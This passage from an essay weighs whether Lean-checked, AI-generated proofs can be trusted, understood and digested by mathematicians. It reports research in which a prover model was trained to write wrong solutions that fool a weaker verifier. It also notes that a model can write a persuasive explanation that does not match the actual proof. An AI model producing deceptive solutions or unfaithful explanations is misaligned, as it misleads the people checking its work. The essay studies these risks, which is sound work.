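2. Any of these could be faulty, and you would need more software to check them.
3. So a Lean check can't end doubt, and a proof that people can't trace for themselves is only "a dogmatic assertion".

They take premise 2 from the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who showed in 1984 that a compiler can insert malicious code into a program whose source code looks normal. They also say that people must trust the AI system that produced the proof. They are wrong about this because the kernel checks every step, whoever or whatever wrote it.

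The rest of the argument correctly shows that certainty isn't available. Con-leche's soundness proof relies on set theory and on Lean's official kernel, and Gödel's theorem rules out a checker that proves its own soundness without assuming anything. But this doesn't make every belief equally dogmatic. Someone who tampered with con-leche's compiler would still have to get a false proof past con-ron and nanoda. Human referees don't solve the problem of who checks the checker any better.

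DeMillo and Lipton's best evidence is the Collatz "disproof" of July. They blame blind spots that Lean's kernel and nanoda shared, but the proof relied on a different bug in each. They also fear that one false lemma could spread through a shared library and make everything built on it worthless. This would be serious, but once someone fixes a bug, they can run all the old proofs through the corrected checker, which nobody can do with the printed literature.

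The record so far is also good. On 20 November Aaronson noted that no AI result with a Lean certificate had been retracted, presumably not counting the Collatz proof, while several without certificates had. But results are retracted only if somebody finds a mistake. If experts had carefully studied all 290 of OpenAI's October results with Lean code and found no false theorems, a standard rule of thumb would put the error rate below 3/290, or about 1%, with 95% confidence. They have studied far fewer, and most of the results are only weeks old.

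### Utility

The third argument grants that the statement is right and the checker perfect, and asks what use the proof would be:

1. A proof is useful because people can learn its ideas and apply them elsewhere.
2. Nobody can learn ideas from an unreadable proof.
3. So an unreadable proof is useless, even if it is correct.

Premise 1 leaves out the theorem, which people can use without knowing the proof. Thurston noted that mathematicians cite papers without always reading them. The 1979 paper even lists a theorem's use as a lemma, and its use by engineers who plug in numbers, among the things that make it believable.

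The Riemann proof already has a use of this kind. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that is always right if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. To check a number n, the test runs a quick calculation with every whole number from 2 up to about 2(ln n)², a limit that Eric Bach later worked out. If n isn't prime, at least one calculation will reveal it. A 100-digit number needs about 106,000 calculations, which a computer can do easily. A programmer who knows nothing about Galois representations can now rely on this test, although other reliable tests already existed.

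DeMillo and Lipton say that a certificate carries a single bit of information, verified or not verified. For P ≠ NP it would carry even less. In information theory, a message expected with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. Aaronson was 96% sure in late November that P ≠ NP, so a certificate for it would give him about 0.06 bits, compared with about 4.6 for a certificate that P = NP. An unexplained proof of P ≠ NP would therefore change few experts' beliefs, and they mostly hope to get an explanation from a proof. This makes the utility argument stronger here than for most theorems, though the argument depends on the proof staying unreadable.

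### Digesting a proof

In *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, Gasarch (2026) nominated "digestion" as the word of the year. He used it to mean turning a machine's proof into one that people understand. He wondered whether people would bother to do this, or would end up like students who get ChatGPT to do their homework and don't read it closely enough to learn anything.

Mathematicians have sometimes verified and shortened a machine-found proof very quickly. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart. Kallel and El Louadi report that five mathematicians published a short version of the proof, which they had verified themselves, on the day of the announcement. This suggests that they had seen the proof earlier.

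The work of explaining a proof of Sendov's conjecture is a better test, because it began with a Lean-checked proof that nobody had yet made readable. The conjecture says that if all of a polynomial's zeros lie within distance 1 of the point 0 in the complex plane, then each zero has a critical point (a point where the derivative is zero) within distance 1 of it. For example, z² − 1 has zeros at 1 and −1 and a critical point at 0, exactly 1 away from both.

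Mathematicians had proved Sendov's conjecture for polynomials of degree up to 8, and Tao had proved it for all sufficiently large degrees, but his method gave no practical way to find how large the degree had to be. In August 2026 Lech Mazur used an AI tool to prove it for every degree. Tao then spent several days simplifying the proof and relating it to earlier work, with a lot of help from AI, as he describes in *A digestion of the proof of Sendov's conjecture* (2026).

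The argument turned out to be "remarkably elementary". Its deepest ingredient is Maclaurin's inequality, which compares different kinds of average. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the ordinary average (2) is at least the square root of the average of the pairwise products (about 1.91), which is at least the cube root of the product of all three (about 1.82). Tao also found that the argument proved a conjecture by Phelps and Rodriguez that is stronger than Sendov's, namely that the nearest critical point is strictly closer than 1, except for polynomials like z² − 1.

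Tao is an unusually able reader who had worked on this problem, so most proofs will probably take longer to digest. But the case shows that a proof can look opaque simply because nobody has cleaned it up yet. Letovsky suggests that many unreadable proofs may have equivalent versions that are much easier to follow, and that people or programs could search for them.

People can also give up on the machine's proof and find their own. In *Even more on AI and math*, a computer scientist describes an open problem that he or she posed in 2015. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it in about an hour, with a proof of more than seven pages. The computer scientist works in this area but couldn't keep all the notation in mind or see the intuition behind the proof. Starting again seemed easier, and it led to a two-page proof of a slightly stronger theorem.

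Knowing the answer in advance helped, so even an unreadable proof can lead to understanding. Knowing that P ≠ NP would help less, since most complexity theorists already believe it. An outline of the proof's main steps might help them more.

### Explanations that don't match the proof

The quickest way to get such an outline is to ask a language model, as Fortnow did for unique games and Rubinstein did for the Riemann proof. But a model can write a convincing explanation of a theorem that doesn't describe the actual proof.

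The first n odd numbers add up to n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. A Lean proof would probably add one odd number at a time and use n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)². A model's explanation of this proof might be that the first and last numbers average n, as do the second and second-last, so the total is n times n. That explanation is correct and easy to remember, but it describes a different proof.

That does no harm here, because the explanation works by itself. In a hard proof, the substitute might have a gap. Models learn from human writing, so they can produce the usual style of explanation for a subject whether or not it fits the code. The Lean code may also contain long stretches that have no simple description, which a smooth account tends to skip. Readers can't use the theorem to test the explanation, because a bad argument can also end in a true statement, and the certificate may even make them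 less careful.

One remedy is to write each main step of the explanation as a separate Lean statement. If Lean can verify every step, and the derivation of the theorem from those steps, the explanation is a sound outline of a proof, even if the original proof worked differently. That would satisfy most people who want to know why P ≠ NP, but not those who want to know how the AI system found its proof.

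Developers could also train models to write proofs that are easier to follow. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school-level maths problems. They trained a strong model, the prover, against a much weaker one, the verifier, which judged whether solutions were correct. In some rounds they rewarded the prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in others for wrong solutions that fooled it. As training went on, people with limited time judged the honest solutions more accurately but the deceptive ones less accurately.

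The researchers also found that rewarding a model only for right answers could make its solutions harder to follow. This supports Gamburd's worry about systems that are rewarded whenever a proof checker accepts their proofs. But training for clarity improved the prover's accuracy less than training for right answers alone did.

With Lean proofs this drawback might be avoidable, since one model could find the proof and another could learn to explain it. For example, the second model could earn a reward whenever a weaker model rebuilt the formal proof from its explanation. But school problems are very far from complexity theory, and an explanation that a small model can follow might still be hard for people.

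### How many readers it would take

Specialists need time to read even clear explanations. Thurston wrote that people in the right subfield can read and understand a 15- or 20-page paper in a few hours or perhaps days. If each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts took one specialist two days, reading them all would take 1,444 working days in total.

That is optimistic for proofs with strange new ideas. Moshkovitz and her colleagues took about three weeks to map the unique games proof. If five people worked on it full-time, that was 75 working days for one problem. The table applies both rates to the October release, with 250 working days in a year:

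| | Easy reading | Hard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Amount to read | 722 manuscripts | 372 problems |
| Working days for each | 2 | 75 |
| Total working days | 1,444 | 27,900 |
| Years for one person | about 6 | about 112 |
| Full-time readers needed if this much came out every month | about 70 | about 1,340 |

The truth is probably somewhere in between, since most of the manuscripts are unlikely to be as strange as the unique games proof. Even so, seventy readers would be hard to find, because each needs to know the right subfield and would have to stop doing their own research. OpenAI's model, by contrast, took about three hours on each problem, and a company can run thousands of copies at once.

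Kallel and El Louadi think the shortage will get worse, because AI makes proofs easier to produce while the number of experts and the time each needs to read a proof stay about the same. The claim about reading time is doubtful, because Tao and Moshkovitz both relied heavily on AI models when they read these proofs, and better models should save readers more time.

Mathematicians have also never read every published theorem. De Millo and colleagues quoted an estimate that mathematicians published 200,000 theorems a year in the 1970s, most of which other people ignored. With so few readers, many minor AI theorems will probably stay unexplained, but experts would put aside almost any other work to read a proof of P ≠ NP.

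Some people are trying to get more explanations written. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, invited everyone from students to professors to help rewrite OpenAI's manuscripts. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposed that universities and journals credit a new "motivated explanation" much as they have credited a new proof. Such credit could matter a lot, because a young mathematician who spends a year explaining a machine's proof currently risks getting little recognition for it.

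### What institutions ask for

DeMillo and Lipton challenge AI companies to choose one important theorem and send someone who can explain it and answer questions at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts nearly all reasonable abstracts for short talks. The challenge is a reasonable way to find out whether anyone understands a proof, but it can't show that a Lean-checked theorem is false. Something similar has already been done for unique games, though the speaker was Moshkovitz rather than someone from OpenAI.

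The million-dollar prize for P versus NP has stricter conditions. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) allow a prize for a proof in either direction, but only if:

- a suitable outlet, normally a refereed journal, has published the solution;
- at least two years have passed since then;
- mathematicians around the world generally accept it;
- the solution answers the official question.

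As evidence of acceptance, the institute may look at articles and books by independent researchers, conferences and awards. A committee of at least three people, including two experts, then examines the solution. This can take a long time. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002, and the institute awarded him the prize in 2010, as Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems?* (2026) recounts, but he turned it down.

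The rules date from 2018 and don't explicitly require anyone to understand the proof, so one could argue that an unreadable proof of P ≠ NP would meet the third condition if mathematicians accepted it because Lean had checked it. The Clay Mathematics Institute seems to disagree. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, called the Riemann announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance", but said that mathematicians had yet to reach the required state of "rigorous human understanding". It added that the principles behind the institute's rules concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". So a certificate would probably not win the prize until somebody could explain the proof. Gasarch has suggested that the money should go to whoever can explain it to the committee.

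Some mathematicians object to the whole enterprise of AI mathematics. In September, Howlett (2026) reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* on a declaration by Fields medallists about a "severe misalignment" between their field and the technology industry. The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) announced its founding the same month. Its members publicly promise not to work for AI companies or publish AI-generated text.

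The day after OpenAI's October release, the Association for Human Mathematics responded with its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026). The group wrote, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." It denied that the release advanced mathematics, called it "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

Aaronson replied that the association speaks only for its members. He agreed that mathematicians should press AI companies to behave better, but thought it untenable to say that nobody should solve open problems with AI. He argued that anyone is free to try to solve a mathematical problem, and that a ban would be impossible to enforce once ordinary subscribers had models this capable. He also saw no argument that holding back would serve the public rather than mathematicians' careers.

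The association's complaint is about how OpenAI behaved and what mathematics is for, so it is no reason to doubt a theorem that Lean has checked. Aaronson also wants to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics. He expects that people who understood the ideas in the October papers could do many new things with them, some of them practical. But he noted that this reason for human understanding disappears if you are happy to let AI models understand and apply the ideas too.
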